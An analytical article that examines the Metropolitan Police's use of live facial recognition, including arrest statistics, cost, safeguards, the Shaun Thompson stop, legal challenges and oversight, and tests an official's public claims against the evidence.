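Chiswick's strongest figures came from the fixed cameras in Croydon. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police reported 173 arrests from 24 operations there, one every 35 minutes, with a single false alert. That works out at roughly 101 hours of scanning and 3.7 arrests for every 10,000 faces.

In January the Met said that the fixed cameras more than halved the average time taken to locate a wanted person, compared with vans. The log is broadly consistent with this. From January to March 2026, Croydon had 89 arrests in just under 51 hours, one every 34 minutes, while the 62 deployments elsewhere had 269 arrests in 319 hours, one every 71 minutes. But the street in Croydon was busier, with about 5,200 faces an hour against 3,200. Per face scanned, the gap was smaller, with one arrest per 2,900 faces in Croydon and one per 3,800 elsewhere. Most of the advantage therefore came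 from the number of people walking past, and a van parked on the same street might have done nearly as well. Biometric Update reported 64 arrests from eight van deployments there in early 2024, slightly more per deployment than in the pilot.

The Met also reported that, compared with the same six months a year earlier, crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent and offences against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. Chiswick cited the overall fall as evidence of how powerful LFR is, and said that "the public can see the difference".

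This kind of comparison shows that crime fell, but not what would have happened without the cameras. To estimate that, the Met would need to compare Croydon with a similar town centre that didn't have them. If crime there had fallen by 8 per cent over the same period, the cameras could account for only about 2.5 points of Croydon's 10.5 per cent fall. If crime there had risen, the cameras' effect might be larger than 10.5 points. The Met did not mention a comparison area in its announcement.

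There are reasons to be cautious about crediting LFR with the fall in crime in Croydon. The Met chose the area because crime was high, and unusually high crime often falls by itself. Crime may also have been falling more widely, since Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* noted that London's murder rate had reached a record low. Officers were on the street during every operation, and their presence alone might have deterred crime. When Chiswick described the Croydon deployment of December 2023, she called LFR "another tactic in a range of tactics" within a wider police operation. Vans had also been scanning faces in Croydon since before the pilot, so the earlier period included LFR too.

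The cameras ran for only about 2 per cent of the hours in those six months. They could still have reduced crime, for instance by helping police take a few prolific offenders off the streets or by making others wary of the area, but the Met would have to show that this happened. In January it promised an evaluation of the pilot "in the coming months", but did not say who would carry it out or whether it would include a comparison area.

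### Is it cheap?

Chiswick told MPs that the technology was already paid for, so the cost of a deployment was that of the officers on the ground. In Storer's *Who governs police AI?*, Daragh Murray, who observed the Met's early trials, put the number of officers at around 15 and said it was "totally up for debate" whether LFR saved any effort. Big Brother Watch's *Want to balance the Met’s books, commissioner?* put the number at about a dozen.

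With 15 officers, Croydon's rate of one arrest every 35 minutes works out at nearly nine officer-hours per arrest. The rate elsewhere in early 2026 works out at about 18. Neither estimate includes planning, setting up or equipment. Even 18 hours might be worthwhile to find someone who has evaded the police for years, and the Met says LFR is much quicker than knocking on doors. But it gives no figure for how long that takes, so the claim of "low cost" is unproven.

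Foot (2025), in *Rights fears as Met ramps up tech use*, reported that the Met planned to double its use of LFR while cutting 1,700 officers and staff. Mick Neville, a former Met detective who founded its unit of "super recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces, criticised the force for "pouring money into technology and not into staff". Through a freedom of information request, he found that the Met had received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects in the year to March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of those identifications, and people made the other 80 per cent.

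His figures concern retrospective identification, in which the police have a picture and need a name. LFR searches the street for people whose names the police already know, so the figures can't show whether it is worth the money. They don't settle whether retrospective searches are worth it either, because they leave out the cost of each identification. Software that produced only a fifth of the results could still be good value if it took seconds and the officers took days.

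Chiswick told Storer that the Met's use of the technology is lawful, follows its published policy and has "rigorous safeguards". None of that addresses Neville's question about money. Chiswick came closer in her 2024 article, where she wrote that facial recognition "augments what an officer can do without replacing them". That may be true of a single deployment, which needs officers to make the stops, but it does not settle how a force that is losing staff should divide its budget between officers and facial recognition.

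## What limits and safeguards does she point to, and do they hold?

When Butler asked her in May 2023 what risks she had identified, Chiswick described the Met's safeguards at each stage of a deployment. She said that the system blurs and deletes the faces of passers-by, officers decide for themselves whether to stop someone, the Met trains those officers and puts up signs, and a superintendent approves the operation. The Met's written policy of September 2024 covers the same safeguards, but it does not always match what she said.

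### Blurring and deletion

"We do not collect data on a live facial recognition deployment," Chiswick told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The only exception she gave was for matches, which the Met could keep for 31 days, or longer for court proceedings.

This is right about biometric templates but not about video. Holgate and Farbey say the policy gives the Met up to 31 days to delete the CCTV footage from a deployment, so pictures of people who matched nobody can exist for a month. The operator sees their faces blurred, but the judges do not say whether the stored copy is blurred too. If it isn't, software could make new templates from it, much as Mansfield's team did with the video it saved in 2022. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the Met does this after ordinary deployments.

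Stringer asked whether any outside body checked Chiswick's statements about blurring and deletion. She offered to show the system to anyone interested and listed several oversight bodies. When he pressed her, she cited the NPL study, but that study measured accuracy and bias, not deletion. Independent confirmation would be valuable because the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* regarded automatic deletion as "crucial".

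### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Chiswick told MPs that if officers doubt a match, "they don't need to do anything". On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past an LFR deployment near London Bridge, and the system matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. The brother was on bail on suspicion of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. Thompson is a Black Londoner in his late thirties who volunteers with Street Fathers, which patrols the streets to keep young people away from violence.

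According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, although he was the alleged victim and had been stopped because he looked like the suspect. He showed them his passport photograph on his phone, and they ended the stop after checking the Police National Computer for information about his brother.

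The officers' conduct is harder to defend than the software's mistake, which is understandable because brothers often look alike. The officers noticed that the match might be wrong, which is the purpose of the human check, but carried on anyway.

Ten weeks earlier, Chiswick had told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that when officers stop the wrong person, they find out through "a fingerprint or another check" and let the person go. Yeung had argued at the same hearing that an alert alone does not give an officer reasonable suspicion, so the person's co-operation has to be voluntary. Because the alternative was arrest, Thompson's co-operation was hardly voluntary. Butler had also raised with Chiswick a January 2022 case in which police wrongly stopped someone near Oxford Circus and carried out biometric checks even after the person had shown identification. Chiswick said she did not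 have the details.

The 2024 policy might not have protected Thompson. Under it, officers should consider why an alert might be wrong, but should still generally approach the person. An alert alone is not grounds for arrest, but if someone is "non-compliant", an officer who honestly believes an arrest is necessary may make it first and complete the checks afterwards. An officer could easily see a refusal to give fingerprints as non-compliance.

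Between January and 10 October 2025, the software wrongly flagged 12 people, and officers let four of them walk on without approaching them. On those figures, the human check prevents about a third of mistaken stops. Such stops are rare mainly because the software now makes so few mistakes, rather than because officers catch them.

The Met settled Thompson's claim about the stop in December 2024 with a payment to him, so no court has ruled on how the officers treated him.

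### Training, signs and authorisation

Chiswick told the Lords that seven officers had extensive training in matching faces and always went out with the vans. Everyone else on a deployment gets a briefing just beforehand, even if they had one two weeks earlier. The briefing covers how the system works, its accuracy, the watchlist and the officers' own unconscious bias. NEC trains the Met's trainers. When Lord Blunkett asked whether there should be a national training programme, she called it a good idea but said "We are not quite there yet".

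Signs are supposed to let people choose whether to pass the cameras. Chiswick told MPs that the Met places them before the area the cameras cover, and that she had seen many people turn around, which she called "absolutely fine". The policy requires these signs and normally advance notice online, with exceptions for urgent deployments and some based on specific intelligence. But avoiding the cameras can attract police attention. Butler described a man who covered his face and ended up with a £90 fine. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch and Thompson's fellow claimant, said an officer at London Bridge in February 2024 told her that covering one's face was "suspicious activity" that entitled him to try to stop someone. Chiswick had dismissed the concern that protesters might face identity checks for wearing masks. The judges refused to admit Carlo's account because it concerned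 how police apply the policy rather than the policy itself.

Under the policy, the applicant must make a written case for the deployment. The superintendent must then consider whether it is likely to achieve its purpose, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit justifies the effect on everyone's rights. Hospitals, schools and places of worship need particular care. Chiswick said she had chosen the rank of superintendent to match the rules for directed surveillance, a form of covert monitoring. South Wales Police requires an assistant chief constable, two ranks higher. In both forces a police officer decides, whereas the European Union's AI Act, as Yeung described it to the Lords, requires judicial authorisation and allows live use only for specific serious crimes.

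### What *Bridges* decided

No Act of Parliament specifically authorises the police to use LFR. Chiswick agreed with this when Baroness Chakrabarti put it to her at the Lords hearing, but said that the *Bridges* judgments "found that common law was sufficient".

South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* appeal in 2020 even though they had the power to use LFR. The common law gives police a duty to prevent and detect crime, and with it a power to take and use photographs for that purpose. They need legislation for physically intrusive methods, such as entering a home or taking a DNA sample. The lower court held that LFR was not intrusive in that sense, and nobody challenged the point on appeal. The force lost because the European Convention on Human Rights also requires an interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law", which means that published rules must be clear enough to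 stop officers using the power arbitrarily.

The Court of Appeal found two gaps in the rules. South Wales Police allowed itself to add people to a watchlist "where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and it had no criteria for where to put the cameras. Chiswick has said that the Met's policy and the College of Policing's national guidance both draw on this ruling. That is a fair account of how the rules developed, but the police wrote those rules themselves after losing in court, and Parliament has never voted on them.

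### A body "with teeth"

Chiswick complains that there is too much oversight and that her overseers ask the wrong questions. In 2023 she listed overseers including the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, the Information Commissioner, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the police inspectorate and an ethics panel. She told MPs she wanted something simpler, with a "deep dive" into how the police use the technology. She put it more strongly to the Lords, saying "I want to be overseen by a body with teeth".

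Her critics agreed that the system was a muddle. Oswald told MPs that many bodies had "fingers in the pie" but nobody was responsible for "the overall cooking". Birtwistle noted that an earlier House of Lords report had counted 30 bodies with some role in police technology. They disagreed with Chiswick about the remedy. A bill then before Parliament would have abolished the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner's role and the surveillance camera code. Chiswick thought that having fewer bodies was "probably helpful". Birtwistle thought the bill would make things worse, because the court in *Bridges* had found the legal framework inadequate even with the code in place. He wanted a regulator with specific powers over biometrics, including scientific standards that systems would have to meet. Oswald wanted a statutory framework with independent advice throughout a project.

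They had the stronger argument. Merging weak regulators does not by itself create a strong one, and Chiswick could not tell Carol Monaghan, another MP on the committee, whether the Information Commissioner would scrutinise the police as closely as the commissioner it was replacing. The ethics panel, for example, set five conditions for using LFR, and Chiswick said the Met follows all of them. When Lord Sandhurst asked whether the Met was obliged to, she said the conditions were not statutory, "but why would we not follow five very good and sensible recommendations". That may be sincere, but it leaves the panel relying on the Met's willingness because it cannot enforce its conditions.

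A Lords committee's questioning also revealed that the Met had neglected an easy form of openness. Lord Filkin asked whether the two forces had registered their use of LFR under the government's algorithmic transparency recording standard, a public register in which organisations describe the algorithms they use. Chiswick's South Wales colleague admitted that force had not. "We have not registered either," Chiswick said, though she maintained that the Met met the requirements. She offered to register and to raise the matter with her national board that Thursday. The Met already published results for every deployment, so this looks more like an oversight than secrecy.

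In January 2024 the Lords committee wrote to the Home Secretary that LFR had no clear legal foundation. It called for legislation, national standards and consistent training.

### Public support

Chiswick often says that the police work by consent, and cites polls as evidence of that consent. In May 2023 she told MPs that surveys from some years earlier had put support for police use of LFR at 70 to 85 per cent. She added that the polling needed renewing and that the answer "depends on the question asked". That December she gave the Lords a lower range of 60 to 80 per cent.

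Baroness Sanderson asked about particular communities. She lives in Brixton, in south London, and described the area as "already quite scarred by stop and search". Chiswick conceded that in a survey by the Mayor's Office, support "starts to drop" among specific groups. She put much of this down to a lack of knowledge, and said people at local meetings often changed their minds once officers had explained the system.

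Some of them surely do, but people who come to a meeting with the police are not typical of those who distrust the police, and a community with long experience of stop and search may understand the technology and still object. A London-wide majority is also weak evidence of consent in the places where the Met uses LFR most, which in 2024 were disproportionately areas with large Black populations. Chiswick told the Lords that some boroughs did not want LFR and that she would like to talk to them. The policy requires an assessment of the effect on the community, but it does not require a borough's agreement to a deployment.

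### How much of London is a hotspot?

The High Court case began as a challenge to the Met's older policy. The Met decided to review that policy in March 2024, three weeks after the Thompson stop, and later accepted that parts of it were unclear and could seem too permissive. Thompson and Carlo then challenged its replacement. They accepted that the police could lawfully use LFR, but argued that the new rules still let officers put cameras in almost any busy place.

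Most deployments are at crime hotspots. The policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Cameras can also go on access routes within about 300 metres. In her second witness statement, Chiswick explained that the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner, so the grid doesn't depend on an individual officer's choice. The Met scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred. It then adjusts the score for crime in neighbouring hexagons, so crime just over a boundary still counts.

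The policy produces a lot of hotspots. Each hexagon covers about a tenth of a square kilometre, so London has roughly 15,000 of them, and a quarter of that is nearly 4,000. Because the policy compares areas only within the same police command, even the safest part of London has some hotspots.

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, calculated for the claimants that 47 per cent of London could count as a hotspot and another 38 per cent as access routes, a total of 85 per cent. Chiswick replied that he had included back gardens, private buildings and the Thames. The Met's modelling put hotspots at 25 per cent of London, and the parts of them where cameras could go at 7.6 per cent. Utley then counted only roads and paths, and calculated that 52 per cent were within hotspots, or 62 per cent with access routes included.

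Chiswick was right about the gardens and the river, but her 7.6 per cent is a misleading measure of how far the rules limit the police. It compares the usable parts of hotspots with the whole of London, including the places where nobody could put a camera. Someone wondering whether they might be scanned on their way to work needs to know what share of the streets qualifies, and Utley's second calculation comes closer to measuring that.

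The difference between 47 and 25 per cent probably arises because the policy lets an area qualify as a hotspot if crime is either high or rising fast. If a quarter of areas pass each test and the two are unrelated, about 44 per cent will pass at least one. The scores Chiswick described measure only the amount of crime, so the policy seems to permit many more hotspots than the Met's grid identifies. The policy also lets the Met identify a hotspot from intelligence or "operational experience" instead of crime data.

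Chiswick had a better answer to the claim that the Met could choose any crowded place. Westfield shopping centre in west London and Thornton Heath were both hotspots, though 97 faces a minute passed the cameras during one deployment at Westfield and fewer than nine a minute at Thornton Heath. Tower Bridge, Tate Modern and Knightsbridge did not qualify, although they are busy. Holgate and Farbey called these observations "powerful".

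### The ruling of April 2026

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They refused to admit Utley's reports, mainly because how much of London a policy covers does not determine whether it is clear or arbitrary. They also refused to admit Chiswick's third witness statement, which replied to Utley, and compared the exchange to a game of ping pong.

The judges focused on whether the policy left decisions to an individual officer's "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". They held that it did not, because its rules on why and where the police may use LFR, and whom they may use it to find, work together, and every deployment must also be proportionate. They read "operational experience" as the force's accumulated knowledge, not one officer's hunch. They therefore found the policy clear enough to count as law, unlike the one in *Bridges*.

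In 2023 Chiswick told MPs that *Bridges* was the reason she would not put someone from Newcastle on a watchlist for Camden. But the Met's barrister, Anya Proops, accepted in court that three categories on the hotspot list, including people wanted by the courts, need no link to the location. The judges saw no problem with this because, they reasoned, adding more names does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. For those categories, then, the Met can choose whether to keep the local limit that Chiswick presented as a legal requirement.

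The judges also noticed that some watchlists from 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same size, and agreed that coincidence would not easily explain this. The Met may have used the same list in different places, which would be hard to reconcile with Chiswick's account of a new list for every deployment. But the claimants had not made this part of their case, so the court reached no conclusion on it.

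The claimants also did not argue that LFR was disproportionate, or that the Met had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider the effect of their decisions on different groups. Their barrister suggested that cameras might end up disproportionately in ethnic minority areas, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" it. The Met can fairly say that its policy is lawful, but the court did not find that scanning millions of people is justified or that the results are fair.

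### From vans to lampposts

In 2023 MPs asked Chiswick whether cameras across London could search for people on a watchlist. She said this was technically possible but the law was an obstacle, and stressed that the Met's system was a closed loop. Mark Travis of South Wales Police, who appeared with her at the Lords, said that moving from a vehicle to fixed infrastructure would be "a big step" and would need clear direction.

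The Met plans to install static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The cameras would be mounted temporarily on structures such as lampposts and monitored remotely, with officers nearby to make the stops. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), however, describes the cameras due on Oxford Street in December as permanent. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) said the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation.

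This is still not the city-wide search that MPs asked about, which Chiswick's answers in 2023 did not rule out. But remote monitoring means that the system is no longer contained in the van. With fixed cameras, "fleeting" scans can also add up, because someone who works on Oxford Street could pass the cameras hundreds of times a year. Holgate and Farbey declined to consider permanent cameras or links to CCTV, calling it speculation, so their ruling does not settle whether the present limits are adequate for either.

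Parliament may have to decide that. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would apply the new framework in England and Wales. The biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, whose role survived the attempt to abolish it, supports the plan but says lawmakers must define the safeguards.

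The proposal is close to what Chiswick asked for in 2023, when she told MPs that regulating each technology separately was "probably not the way forward". She said a law of that kind would be out of date by the time it passed, and that broader legislation would last longer. A single watchdog covering future technologies fits that view, and it would have the power she wanted if it could stop deployments as well as advise on them. The Oxford Street cameras are due to start before Parliament has settled the question.
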